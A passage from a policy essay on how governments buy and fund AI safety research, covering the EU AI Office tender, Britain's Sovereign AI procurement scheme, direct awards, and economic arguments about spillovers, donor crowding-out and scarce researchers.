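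SamuelK had complained that standard consultants usually win such tenders "by default" because they know the paperwork. The known results only partly support this. Specialists lead one lot worth €1.8 million, and consultancies appear to lead two lots worth €3.2 million together. The leaders of the other three lots, which make up 45% of the budget, are missing from these accounts. The result for Lot 3 would be the most informative, because it covers loss of control, which many AI safety groups exist to study and on which consultancies have done little work.

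Lot 1 is good evidence that a specialist group about three years old can win a public contract without any procurement preference. It is weaker evidence about typical young groups, since FAR.AI had much more money than most and had experienced partners. The smaller organisations in this tender mostly entered as partners or subcontractors, in line with SamuelK's advice.

A contract of this size also does not support an organisation for long. If the six organisations in Lot 1 shared the money equally, each would receive €100,000 a year, roughly the cost of one researcher. Donors are paying for some of the work that the AI Office wants. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes a $500,000 grant to FAR.AI for the tests it is developing for the Office's consortium on manipulation. FAR.AI is a subcontractor on Lot 4, which is worth only €1.2 million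 in total. Apart Research received $200,000 for a six-month task force that also tests models for manipulation for the Office.

Founders Pledge, which directs donations to charities, explained that the groups needed money before the Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. The donors may be paying for tests that the Commission did not order, which would give Europe extra research, or the Commission may have set its budgets too low to cover the cost of the work. Either way, price becomes a less reliable guide to efficiency, because a non-profit with donor support can underbid a company that has to recover all its costs, even if the company does the work more cheaply.

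More European contracts are likely. The Brussels Times' *EU action plan targets AI misuse* reports that the Commission will issue a call for a European capacity to evaluate advanced models for cybersecurity, which the Commission expects to be operating in 2027. By then, Capgemini's consortium will have a directly relevant contract to cite. Early winners in a new market can become hard to displace, and this applies to FAR.AI and SecureBio as much as to the consultancies.

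### Britain's procurement scheme for small AI firms

Britain has gone further in changing the entry rules. On 31 August 2026 the government opened the first competitions under the Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Scheme. Sovereign AI is a state body that invests in British AI companies and helps them get computing power and customers. According to HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026), rules on turnover, reserves and track record have kept small companies out of public contracts.

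The scheme has up to £100 million to spend over its lifetime. Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026) puts the contracts at £250,000 to £10 million each, with most around £1 million to £3 million. At £2 million each, the budget would pay for 50 contracts. Applicants need no minimum turnover, net assets or cash reserves. If bidders had to have a turnover of twice the contract's yearly value, a firm would need £4 million to bid for a one-year contract worth £2 million, and few start-ups have that.

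Suppliers keep the intellectual property they create, and the government encourages them to sell it elsewhere. They may also receive some payment upfront, but only where a shortage of cash would otherwise keep a smaller company out. That is more generous than the AI Security Institute's grants, which the Institute pays in arrears. Upfront payment is discretionary, so a founder deciding whether to bid does not know if the money will come early.

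The Treasury describes the scheme as a level playing field for firms of any size, but Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* limits it to UK-registered start-ups and small and medium-sized enterprises that build AI capabilities in the country. The scheme combines a set-aside with a waiver of financial tests. Small and medium-sized firms need not be young, so a 20-year-old software consultancy with 150 staff could qualify and compete against a start-up with five.

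Three of the four opening challenges concern health service productivity, the efficiency of public computing infrastructure, and AI for defence. The fourth, which the National Cyber Security Centre supports, is about the safe adoption of AI agents. Sovereign AI wants a method, ideally automated, that lets an organisation's head of security judge the risk of using a particular agent for a particular purpose. Firms may also propose ways to reduce that risk through system design, monitoring and controls. The government prefers solutions that many organisations can adopt, such as those built on open-source software.

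Some AI safety work fits this challenge well. Researchers who build monitors to catch an agent that exceeds its instructions are already working on much the same problem. But the customer is an organisation that wants to use agents, and a successful product will make it more comfortable doing so. The challenge does not cover whether the underlying model is aligned or whether anyone should deploy it. A safety group that built its business on such contracts might gradually favour work its customers welcome over research that could give them reason to stop using agents.

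The scheme's clearest omission is early research, including the alignment theory and interpretability work that grants have supported. The Treasury wants technology that has moved beyond that stage, and Sovereign AI describes developing, piloting and validating new capabilities before wider use. A company with a working monitor could apply, but Timaeus's mathematical studies of neural networks would be a poor fit because they have not yet produced anything a hospital or ministry could test.

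Non-profits' prospects are less certain. Sovereign AI's description of the scheme refers throughout to companies, founders and commercial growth, and does not mention charities. Many British non-profits are registered companies and might qualify as small enterprises if the competition guidance allows it. But the scheme is meant to create products, so an applicant with no plan to sell one would be badly placed. Apollo Research, which became ineligible for the Challenge Fund when it gave up its non-profit form, looks like a much better fit, provided it bids through a UK-registered company.

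Foreign groups have to register in Britain and build there. This would exclude SaferAI, for example, which is based in Paris and has already worked for the British government. The restriction makes sense if the aim is to strengthen British industry, but it makes the best assessment of AI agents harder to get, because it removes good candidates from a field that has few. techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, wants the state to judge firms by their building, hiring and investment in Britain rather than by where they come from. Its members include foreign companies that would benefit from this approach, but it would also let in a foreign safety group with a laboratory in London.

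The waiver also leaves some barriers in place. Sovereign AI says it has dropped requirements on turnover, net assets and reserves. The Treasury claims to have removed the track record barrier too, but Sovereign AI does not list it, and assessors could still give more marks to a firm with past contracts. Neither promises anything on security clearance, which could matter a good deal in the defence challenge. The smallest contract, at £250,000, is larger than the biggest Challenge Fund grant, at £200,000. A team of three might find a first contract of £50,000 more useful than the right to compete for one of £2 million.

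Winning firms may also get other help from Sovereign AI, which refunds visa costs for some of the companies it supports when they recruit researchers from abroad. A separate programme, now closed to applications, offered start-ups up to a million processor hours on Britain's public supercomputers, and its priorities included trust and assurance. Such help could be worth as much as the contract to a safety company, which would be short of both people and computing power.

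### The new money in the October Budget

The government added to the scheme in the October 2026 Budget, before it had announced any winners. HM Treasury put the addition at £60 million, for work on health and care and on AI security, assurance and safe adoption. If all of it is new, the scheme will have up to £160 million. The Treasury does not say how the £60 million is divided between health and security. An even split would give the security side £30 million, slightly more than the £27 million Alignment Project.

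techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) gives a different figure, £80 million for research procurement. It lists this under a heading of £140 million for Sovereign AI and related initiatives, next to £60 million for Sovereign AI's investment fund and £18 million to £20 million for a chip design academy. Those items add up to about £160 million, which is £20 million too much. The Treasury's own figures are £60 million for procurement, £60 million for the fund and £18 million for the academy, or £138 million in all. They fit techUK's heading much better than techUK's own items do.

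techUK, or someone it relied on, probably counted the chip academy in the £80 million and then listed it again. The Treasury issued its text before the Budget, so a late increase of £20 million is possible, but the heading should then have risen too. £60 million is the better figure.

techUK had asked for more money for the scheme and welcomed it. It also pointed out that the government's plan for trusted third-party assurance, in which independent bodies check AI systems, has no budget of its own. Assurance firms will therefore have to compete for procurement money under whatever challenges the government chooses to set. Small security firms have one more possible source in the same package, a £25 million challenge fund for AI and cybersecurity innovators. It is part of a plan to strengthen national cyber defences, and safety research is not its purpose.

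Studies of older schemes have measured what set-asides cost and whether early payment helps small suppliers, but the British scheme is too new to evaluate in this way. The government could prepare for an evaluation now by recording which applicants would have failed the old turnover rules. If nearly all the winners could have met those rules, the waiver will have changed very little.

### Awards without an open competition

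Governments can also award a contract directly to a chosen supplier, without competition. The British government did this on 2 October 2025, when it hired SaferAI to review the AI Security Institute's methods for assessing risk. DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial's *Justification* (2025) records a price of £63,542.92 and a single tender. The legal ground was an "absence of competition for technical reasons", and the buyer used almost the same words in the form's explanation field.

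SaferAI may well have been the best choice. Reviewing a government's risk methods takes rare expertise, and for a contract of this size, a full tender could have used up a noticeable part of the budget in staff time. But it is hard to believe that no other organisation could have done the review. GovAI, for example, belongs to the same European consortium and works on threat modelling. The contract also called for more care than usual because the Institute's parent department was choosing who would examine the Institute. A reviewer that hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient, and the notice does not explain how the department guarded against this.

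The notice also shows that suppliers can face little pressure on price. It lists £64,000 as the highest offer the buyer considered, although only one supplier submitted a tender. If £64,000 was the budget, SaferAI's price was £457 below it. The price may still have been fair, but there was no rival bid to compare it with.

The department explained a larger direct award more fully. DSIT's *International Resource* (2025) announced a £720,000 contract with Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, to deliver the next International AI Safety Report. Mila had delivered the two previous editions, chaired by its founder, Yoshua Bengio. Changing the supplier would have meant rebuilding the team behind a report that many governments rely on. The department published its plan as a transparency notice, which British law requires before a direct award, so rivals had time to object. It published the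 SaferAI notice on the day that contract was concluded.

Mila is a large, old institute, so direct awards do not especially favour young groups. These awards go to organisations that officials already know. Bengio now also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, so outsiders will reasonably want written reasons each time money goes to a group close to the government's advisers.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has bought evaluations from SecureBio. SecureBio calls its European work its second major government contract of this kind, after the one from CAISI. It does not give the value of the American contract or say how CAISI chose SecureBio, so the contract may or may not have been a direct award. Having one government customer may have helped SecureBio win another, which is the benefit that the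 British scheme is meant to give its start-ups.

The argument for direct awards rests largely on speed. Bids for the European tender were due in August 2025, and Technopolis first met the AI Office about five months later, in January 2026. A new generation of models can appear in that time. American agencies have even less time. Founders Pledge reports that an executive order of June 2026 gives them up to 30 days of early access to a new model. No agency could run a tender in that period, so it would need to have its testers under contract beforehand. ARIA's cancelled competition shows how quickly a research plan in this field can go out of date.

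Defenders of direct awards can also argue that there are few qualified suppliers. SaferAI appears in both the British direct award and Lot 1 of the European tender, and FAR.AI appears in two of the European lots. If only three groups in the world can do a job and two of them are busy, a tender delays the work without changing who gets it, and takes up the time of researchers who could be testing models.

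Officials tend to think of the groups they have met, so when they justify a direct award by citing "few qualified suppliers", they may partly mean few suppliers they know. A new group in Warsaw or Toronto cannot show that other qualified suppliers exist if nobody invites it to bid. Each direct award also gives the winner another contract to cite, so its advantage over newer groups grows even without corruption. For young groups without connections, an open tender with low entry requirements is better than a direct award, even if it takes longer.

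Some contracts fall between direct award and open competition. In July 2025 the AI Security Institute chose a research partner to test models for cyber and autonomous capabilities (Find Tender, *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*). It used a standing list of approved AI suppliers, which firms can join by passing basic checks, and judged bids 70% on quality, 20% on price and 10% on social value, meaning wider benefits such as jobs and training. The official form still classes the contract as an award without a prior call for competition, so counts of direct awards based on that label will be too high.

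Weights of 70 points for quality, 20 for price and 10 for social value favour good researchers over cheap ones. Under a common scoring method, the lowest bid gets all 20 points for price, and one that costs 25% more gets 16. The more expensive bidder needs only four more quality points to tie. The social value points may be harder for a small group to earn, because it is less likely to have an apprenticeship programme or someone to describe it in the bid.

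The Institute has also paid an intermediary to deal with outside testers. Contracts Finder (2025), a government register, lists a £2.3 million contract to administer a fund that bought evaluations of dangerous capabilities between October 2024 and March 2025. Stotles' *AISI Evaluation Sourcing Fund Administration* identifies the supplier as Smarter Society. The sum presumably includes payments to the testers, as it would be very high for five months of administration alone. An intermediary can make small purchases quickly and spare each tester a full government tender. However, it takes a fee, and the register shows one large contract where there may have been dozens of small ones.

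A standing list of suppliers run by the Institute itself would be easier to follow. In January 2025 its department invited suppliers to discuss one (DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial, *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework*, 2025). Such a list could give young groups most of what they want from direct awards, including speed, if they could join at any time and the entry checks suited the small contracts they would start with. If the Institute instead admitted suppliers once and closed the list for four years, it would shut out every group founded in the meantime, and those groups could make up a large part of the AI safety field.

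## Arguments for supporting young groups

The economic case for public spending on research long predates AI safety and does not depend on who does the research. The economists Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962) argued that companies do too little basic research because much of the benefit goes to other people, an effect economists call spillovers. The case for favouring young groups needs further arguments, and most of those favour outside groups of any age.

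### When useful research goes undone

Suppose a project costs C and is worth B to society, and whoever pays for it gets back a share s of that value. A company seeking a profit won't fund the project if sB is less than C, but society gains whenever B is greater than C. According to the spillover argument, public money can therefore do some good when B is between C and C/s.

Suppose a method for detecting deception in language models would cost £1 million to develop and be worth £5 million to everyone affected. A developer that expects to keep 10% of the value would get back only £500,000, so it would not start. At that share, it would pay for a £1 million project only if the project were worth more than £10 million to society. If it expected to keep 30%, it would get back £1.5 million and do the work without help.

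On these figures, the state could persuade the first developer to do the project for slightly more than £500,000, while a young non-profit with nothing to sell would need the full £1 million. But officials do not know how much of the value a developer will keep, and the developer has an incentive to understate it. If the true share is 30%, the subsidy pays for research that would have happened anyway. With a non-profit that has no other money, the state pays more but can be more confident that it is funding research that would not otherwise have happened.

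Donors complicate the condition because they care about benefits to strangers and may fund a project even if they get nothing back. AI safety has such donors, so some of the research that companies don't do will happen without government funding. A national government also gets only part of the benefit. If Britain received 4% of the £5 million, its share would be £200,000. Because the benefit is spread across countries, they have a good reason to split the cost, as they do in the Alignment Project.

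Developers could in principle split the cost of safety research. If five of them each expected to keep 10% of the benefits, they would together gain £2.5 million from a project costing £1 million, but each would prefer the others to pay. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, describes safety research as a public good that developers fail to coordinate on. He suggests a matching scheme called quadratic financing, in which a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers gave £10,000 each, the project would receive £160,000, including £120,000 from the state, whereas the state would add nothing to £40,000 from a single developer.

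The scheme directs public money to research that several developers want, so officials don't have to guess what is useful. A young group with a good technique could do well under it. But a group whose research might embarrass every developer would get no contributions and therefore no matching funds, so the scheme could not be the only source of public funding.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives reasons to expect large spillovers from AI safety research. This research mostly produces ideas and algorithms, which other firms can copy more easily than machines, and exploratory work is expensive before anyone knows whether it will succeed. Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted society to give safety research more or much more priority. He works for a company that insures AI products and argues for compulsory insurance, so he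 has an interest in finding that the market fails. The survey supports him only loosely, since a researcher can want more safety work without wanting the state to pay for it.

### How far developers profit from safety

Companies profit from some kinds of safety. Trout's example is hallucination, a model's tendency to present invented claims as fact. Customers notice it, and it keeps AI out of important work, so a developer that solved it would have a large advantage over its rivals.

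In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a developer that supplies a language model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The developer decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over the fee. Each agency may add safety training on its own data before it competes for customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency bears the cost. More training data makes such accidents rarer, with diminishing returns.

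The agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. It counts those customers as a gain, but the industry as a whole has no more customers than before.

In a rough calculation using Tsoy's formulas, five agencies that do some of the training themselves invest about 53% more in safety than is best for industry profits, but about 3% less than is best for companies and consumers together. The calculation assumes that the agencies' services are moderately similar (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1) and that doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents that more data could prevent. Even the combined measure for companies and consumers leaves out any direct harm to consumers from accidents, so the agencies' investment is excessive only from the point of view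 of the industry's owners.

The developer may invest too little in safety even to maximise industry profits, because the spillover problem also applies to its paying customers, who share the gains from safer models. Suppose the developer has half the bargaining power and charges a flat subscription, and the usefulness of its data to the agencies grows with the square root of the amount. If the agencies also train the model, the developer collects a quarter of the safety data that would maximise industry profits.

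A government could respond with audits, fines or subsidies. In the model, audits that enforce a minimum level of safety never reduce investment, and fines for accidents increase it. Neither requires extra public funds, but both cut profits, and strict rules might slow AI adoption or drive the developer out of the market. Subsidies raise both safety and profits at the taxpayer's expense. Tsoy suggests recovering part of a subsidy to the developer by taxing the companies that benefit.

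So for everyday errors, a government may get what it wants by regulating, without funding research. However, the model assumes perfect enforcement, and an audit needs a reliable test and people able to run it. The European Commission is buying both from FAR.AI, among other things. The model also leaves out independent research groups, so it cannot show whether a subsidy would do more good there than at a developer.

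Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks. A developer has little commercial incentive to prevent a disaster that may never happen, and it cannot pay a fine larger than its assets. Both of Trout's papers rely on this limit, which lawyers call the judgment-proof problem. Public funding is therefore easier to justify for research on rare disasters than for making chatbots more reliable.

### The research that companies neglect

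*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted the papers on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of the 80 papers it found, 31 were about improving the use of human feedback in training, 19 about interpretability, 10 about robustness to unusual or hostile inputs, and 9 about safety evaluations. Only 11 covered other topics.

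They expected three neglected subjects to stay neglected. They found two papers on "safety by design", the search for kinds of AI that are safer than today's neural networks, and one on "model organisms", simple AI systems that researchers deliberately make deceptive to study deception. They found no papers on the risks that arise when several AI systems interact.

Commercial incentives explain much of this pattern. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful, so companies have a reason to improve it. A model organism does little to improve the product. It may alarm the public or encourage regulation, and after an accident it may help prove in court that the company knew of the danger. When several companies' systems cause harm together, it is hard to tell which company is to blame, so each has less reason to study the problem.

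Published papers are an imperfect measure of effort. Companies may keep robustness research secret to avoid helping attackers, and the search missed some of DeepMind's work on interacting systems because of the papers' titles or lead authors. Anthropic researchers had also pioneered work on model organisms, despite the weak commercial incentive. The count is now more than two years old, so a government that wanted to fund neglected subjects would need a new one.

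Forecasts of what other funders will support are uncertain too. Delaney and colleagues expected AI with mathematical guarantees, a branch of safety by design, to get plenty of attention even without the companies, because ARIA was funding it. ARIA later cancelled its largest competition in that field.

### Unproven groups and their funders

One argument for supporting young groups is that good new groups struggle to raise money. A bank that lends to a research group can recover little if the group fails, because its main asset is its staff, who can leave. A donor may be willing to lose the money but still has to judge people with no track record.

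Suppose ten new groups each ask a donor for £1 million. Three would each produce research worth £4 million, and the other seven would produce nothing of value. The donor cannot tell them apart, so a £1 million grant to one of them buys research worth £1.2 million on average. An established institute would produce research worth £2 million with the same grant, so the donor funds the institute, although three of the new groups would have been twice as productive.

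Better information would solve the problem. If a £50,000 trial reliably identified the good groups, ten trials would cost £500,000, and full grants to the three good groups would cost another £3 million. The donor would get £12 million of research for £3.5 million, or about £3.40 for each pound spent. Real trials are less reliable, but Timaeus's first $143,000 in funding served a similar purpose, and larger donors followed.

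It is less clear that the state should pay for the trials. Specialist donors have funded AI safety for years and may judge new groups better than most officials. They can also move quickly when they know the people involved, as they did with Resolution's $160 million grant. The financing argument applies better to founders those donors do not know, perhaps because they live in another city or work on an unfashionable subject. A body like the AI Security Institute, which employs its own researchers, could assess such founders better than an ordinary ministry.

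A government that reserves £10 million for young groups still has to decide which of them are good, and it has ruled out any established institute that might have been better than all of them. The argument supports small first grants, with more money for groups that do well, rather than a set-aside.

Much of the field is also so new that hardly anyone has long experience in it. Trout traces research on controlling untrustworthy AI systems to a single paper, which first appeared in December 2023. No consultancy can have a ten-year record in that subject, so a buyer that asks for one will mostly learn about the bidder's experience in other fields.

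### Independence from developers

Arrow also gave a reason why established firms might neglect some innovations. Suppose a developer earns £100 million from its current product, and a safer design would earn £120 million. The developer would gain only £20 million by switching, because it would lose its old income, while a newcomer would gain the full £120 million. If the design costs £50 million to develop, only the newcomer has a reason to pay for it.

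An established developer may still invest if it expects a newcomer to take its customers. Most young safety groups do not plan to sell a rival AI model, so the prospect of profit from one is not what motivates them. The more relevant conflict of interest arises when testing reveals a dangerous capability in a new model. The developer may have to delay the release, while an outside group loses nothing by finding the capability and may gain a reputation.

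Delaney and colleagues point out that companies have a reason to design evaluations that their own models can pass. They warn that hiring outsiders does not fully solve this, since a developer may prefer lenient testers, and they compare the problem to the temptation accountants face when auditing the companies that pay them. They therefore want governments and philanthropists to support evaluations regardless of how much developers spend on them.

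This is a good argument for public money, but a group's independence depends on where its income comes from. A three-year-old group that gets 60% of its income from one developer would struggle without that contract, so it has a strong reason not to offend the developer. A university or a large testing laboratory could lose the same contract and carry on. So could a consultancy, though it may be selling the developer other services. A government that wants independent testers should ask bidders what share of their income comes from AI developers and set a limit on it. That would be a better test than the year they registered.

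### Several approaches at once

Nobody knows which approach to AI safety will work, so it is worth trying several. If five approaches each have a 20% chance of success and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is about 67%. If five groups all depend on the same idea, their combined chance is only 20%, however good their researchers are. Delaney and colleagues similarly suggest that outside funders back different approaches from those the companies pursue.

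Dividing the money can also reduce the chance of success. Suppose a single group with £10 million has a 40% chance of success, but five groups with £2 million each are too small to do the work properly and have a 5% chance each. The chance that at least one of the five succeeds is then about 23%. Funding several groups is more useful when a small team can test an idea properly, as in some mathematical work, than when every project needs large amounts of computing power.

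Young groups may also be less varied than one would expect from their number. Apollo Research, FAR.AI and Timaeus have all received money from Coefficient Giving or its predecessor, and Resolution's staff come partly from Timaeus and the AI Security Institute. People who have worked together and answer to the same funder may well make the same mistakes. A professor outside this circle could add more diversity than another group from within it. This is a reason to choose projects that rest on different assumptions, whoever proposes them.

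### What developers have and young groups lack

The strongest objection to all these arguments is that AI developers lead in models, computing power and researchers. Delaney and colleagues add that developers can use their unreleased models to speed up their own safety research, which outsiders cannot do. If AI does a growing share of research, this advantage will probably grow too. Even an independent and original young group might end up studying outdated problems with outdated models.

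How much a research group needs a developer's help depends on the subject. Testing an unreleased model requires the developer's permission. Interpretability research can often use smaller models, which is one reason Delaney and colleagues think it suits universities. Much mathematical theory needs no model at all. The case for supporting a small outside group is strongest where the group can do good work without a developer's help and the developer has little reason to do that work itself.

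A government could fund tests of the newest models only once the developer has signed an access agreement, so that it does not pay researchers to wait for a model they never receive. But the developer could then choose its own testers by refusing to sign with anyone it disliked. Legally requiring developers to give access to testers the government selects would avoid this, and would do more for the testers' independence than a procurement preference.

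### Subsidies that hold researchers in place

An influential economic model in *Innovation, Reallocation, and Growth* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and colleagues, 2018) gives a different reason to be wary of funding established firms. In the model, firms compete for the same skilled workers but differ in their capacity to innovate. New firms enter and unsuccessful ones close. The economists estimated the model from American census data on firms' output, research spending and patents.

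In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, research subsidies for established firms ("incumbents") do badly because they also help less innovative firms survive and grow, and those firms keep skilled workers whom better firms could use. Suppose a researcher produces three useful results a year at a good firm and one at a poor firm. If a subsidy keeps 20 researchers at the poor firm who would otherwise have moved to the good one, the economy loses 40 results a year, in addition to the cost of the subsidy. In the model, taxing incumbents for staying in business would improve welfare by about 1.4%, because the less productive firms would close and release their researchers.

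In the 2018 version, the released researchers go to the more innovative incumbents, so the gain comes from firms' quality rather than their youth. An earlier draft, *Innovation, reallocation and growth* (2013), gave new firms a larger role. In that draft, a subsidy to incumbents' research worth 5% of GDP reduced welfare by about 1.5% because it discouraged promising firms from entering. The published article supersedes that estimate, so a government should not rely on the draft to justify a preference for young firms.

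Parts of the model fit AI safety well. Experienced researchers are scarce, as Resolution's founders admit, and research groups surely differ in how much they achieve with the same people. A grant that keeps a weak group open therefore uses money and may also keep researchers out of groups where they would achieve more.

Other parts of the comparison with companies fit badly. A company that makes poor products eventually loses its customers, but a non-profit that does poor research can survive as long as its donors like it. Output and patents are also poor measures of whether AI has become safer. And it is not obvious that AI developers correspond to the weak firms, since a good researcher may achieve more at a developer, with a better model and more computing power.

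The model also implies a risk in funding young groups. A group that wins a grant two years after its founding and has it renewed for ten years becomes an incumbent, and public money may then be keeping its researchers from moving to newer groups. Taxing non-profits for staying open would be absurd, but a government could make its grants temporary and ask each group to compete again with newer ones, though it would have to accept that some groups will close.

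### Subsidies in a race

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, find that favouring the more safety-conscious developer can make a disaster more likely. In their model, competing developers buy computing power and divide it between performance, which improves their chance of winning the race, and safety, which reduces the risk of a disaster that would hurt everyone. A developer counts as more safety-conscious if it believes that safety is harder to achieve.

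A subsidy makes the careful developer more competitive, and its rival may cut back on safety to keep up. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two developers has a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster, so the chance that both do is 81%. If the subsidy raises the careful developer's chance to 93% but the rival's falls to 80%, the combined chance falls to about 74%. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more careful often reduces safety.

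The result changes when the gap between the developers is large. If only the winner of the race can cause a disaster and one developer thinks safety is trivially easy, it is better to subsidise the other. A very large subsidy to a single developer also works, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. Public grants to young groups are far too small to have that effect on the leading AI companies.

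Jensen and colleagues could not prove most of these results, so they had a computer find the developers' best strategies under many combinations of assumptions and checked whether the same pattern appeared. The results also depend on what "safety-conscious" means. If it means that a developer expects to suffer more from a disaster, under many assumptions it is better to subsidise the less careful developer. That developer can then worry a little less about winning, while its careful rival makes few cuts to safety in response.

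The warning applies to developers that want to win the race. Jensen and colleagues say it does not apply to someone who cares only about safety. Timaeus studies how neural networks work and does not sell a competing model, so a grant to Timaeus gives developers no rival to keep up with. LawZero is harder to classify because it is building its own AI system. If that system competed with commercial models on performance, the warning would apply even though LawZero is a non-profit.

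Research groups can still affect the race indirectly. Training on human feedback did so by making chatbots more useful as well as safer. But the model directly concerns cheap computing power, which some governments now offer. Officials who give it to a young group should ask whether the group will use it to study AI systems or to build a competitor. If the group will build a competitor, officials could require a certain level of safety in return, which Jensen and colleagues suggest for further study.

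## Arguments against: displaced money and scarce researchers

A grant can be poor value even if the group receiving it takes no part in the race between developers. Donors may respond by giving less, and if there are few researchers to hire, much of the remaining money will raise the pay of people already in the field. Both effects weaken the case for public spending on safety research of any kind. They also make a favoured group's growth a misleading sign of success, though they alone don't determine whether a government should favour young groups.

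### How donors can undo a public grant

*Pareto optimal redistribution and private charity* (Warr, 1982) found that under certain conditions donors cut their gifts by exactly a dollar for every dollar the government takes from them and gives to the same cause. Economists call this the neutrality result. *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution* (Warr, 1983) gave a general proof, which *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) extended.

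Suppose several donors pay for safety research. Each cares how much money she keeps for other purposes and how much research receives in total, but not who provides it. Call one donor's income w, her gift g and everyone else's gifts H. She keeps w − g, and research receives g + H. These amounts add up to w + H, so in effect she is dividing w + H between herself and research.

The government now taxes her t, taxes the other donors s, and spends t + s on research. If the others cut their gifts by s, then before she gives anything, research has H − s from them and t + s from the government, for a total of H + t. Her income has fallen to w − t, so she still has w + H to divide. She prefers the same division as before and gets it by cutting her gift by t. Every other donor reasons the same way, so research ends up with the same total.

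Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, tested this on groups of three students, each of whom could put up to seven tokens into a common fund. If all the students cared only about their own payoffs, each would give three. When Andreoni made two of those tokens compulsory, theory predicted that each student would add only one more, keeping the group's total at nine. In practice, the students cut their voluntary contributions by about 72% of the compulsory amount.

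The proof works only if everyone who pays the tax was already giving at least that much, because nobody can cut a gift below zero. Most British taxpayers give nothing to AI safety research. Coefficient Giving, which supports several of the best-known groups, is American, so a British grant leaves it with almost no extra tax to offset by giving less. It may still give less when it sees that the state is paying.

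For example, a donor has £1 million a year and chooses her gift to maximise 0.7 ln x + 0.3 ln G, where x is the money she keeps and G is total research funding. She therefore wants 30% of whatever she has to divide to go to research, and without public money she gives £300,000. If the government taxes her £100,000 and spends it on research, she gives £200,000, so total research funding and the money she keeps are unchanged. If other taxpayers provide the £100,000, she has in effect £1.1 million to divide and wants £330,000 to go to research. She gives £230,000, so the grant adds £30,000 to total research funding.

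The government could have achieved the same result by giving the £100,000 to the donor. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, describe a similar case, in which moving income from non-donors to a donor can leave all of them better off.

Neutrality also weakens if donors value their own gifts. *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (Andreoni, 1990) argued that people give partly out of guilt, sympathy, social pressure or a "warm glow", and a government grant does not satisfy these motives. Warm glow presumably matters less to a foundation than to a person who gives £50, but a foundation may value its influence over what a group studies. Suppose the donor cares equally about total funding G and her own gift g, and maximises 0.7 ln x + 0.15 ln G + 0.15 ln g. She still gives £300,000 without public money, but she cuts her gift by less in response to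 the grant.

| Who pays for the £100,000 grant | What the donor values in research funding | Her gift | Total for research | Share of the grant offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The donor | The total only | £200,000 | £300,000 | 100% |
| Other taxpayers | The total only | £230,000 | £330,000 | 70% |
| The donor | The total and her own gift | £241,000 | £341,000 | 59% |
| Other taxpayers | The total and her own gift | £270,000 | £370,000 | 30% |

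*Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) showed that the pure version of the theory predicts a shrinking fraction of givers as the population grows, until almost nobody gives. This is a well-known weakness of the theory, because the prediction is plainly wrong for the Red Cross, though it is less obviously wrong for AI safety, to which most people have never given anything.

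Allowing for warm glow doesn't settle the size of the effect either. According to *Andreoni-Mcguire Algorithm and the Limits of Warm-Glow Giving*, donors in a large economy offset the whole of a grant if each of them would stop giving at some level of total funding, but none of it if a meaningful share would never stop. Theory is compatible with almost any figure, so the effect has to be measured.

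Warr also pointed out that a government can change what donors gain from giving a little more. If the state adds 50p to every pound a donor gives, the recipient loses 50p of state money for each pound she cuts from her gift. ARIA's demand for £3.6 million in outside pledges worked a little like this, since an applicant could not get the £18 million without them.

### Leaving a group and leaving the field

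These models include only one charitable cause, but a donor who leaves one safety group can fund another. Suppose the state takes over a donor's £100,000 grant to an interpretability group, and the donor moves the whole sum to a group that tests AI models. The field has gained £100,000 even though the first group has gained nothing. An official who looked only at the first group's accounts would wrongly conclude that the state's grant had failed.

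The field can still lose money indirectly. Warr's proof does not extend directly to several causes, but Andreoni noted in 1993 that a person who gives to two causes can link them. In this example, a second donor who supports only the testing group may respond to the new £100,000 by moving £60,000 of her own to malaria prevention, so the field gains £40,000. This would not appear in the interpretability group's accounts, and the first donor may never hear of it.

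The relevant figure is therefore c, the private funding that the field loses as a share of the public money it receives. If the state pays for something that Coefficient Giving was about to fund, the field gains only whatever Coefficient Giving does with the savings. The figure may be lower for a group that donors have overlooked than for one they already admire. It can be negative when public money attracts private money, as may have happened with Founders Pledge's grants for tests that the European AI Office will use.

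### More money for the same researchers

*Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that the neutrality result also fails when contributors take account of how their gifts change prices. In a field as small as AI safety, the price a large grant is most likely to change is researchers' pay.

Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, criticised American research subsidies for ignoring the limited supply of researchers. Spending on research is the number of researchers multiplied by their average pay. A firm with a grant can hire more people, but if the total number is fixed, not all firms can do so at once. Instead, they bid up pay until it absorbs the money. Romer stressed that this problem is separate from crowding out, because even if a subsidy raises total spending by its full amount, the country may get no more research.

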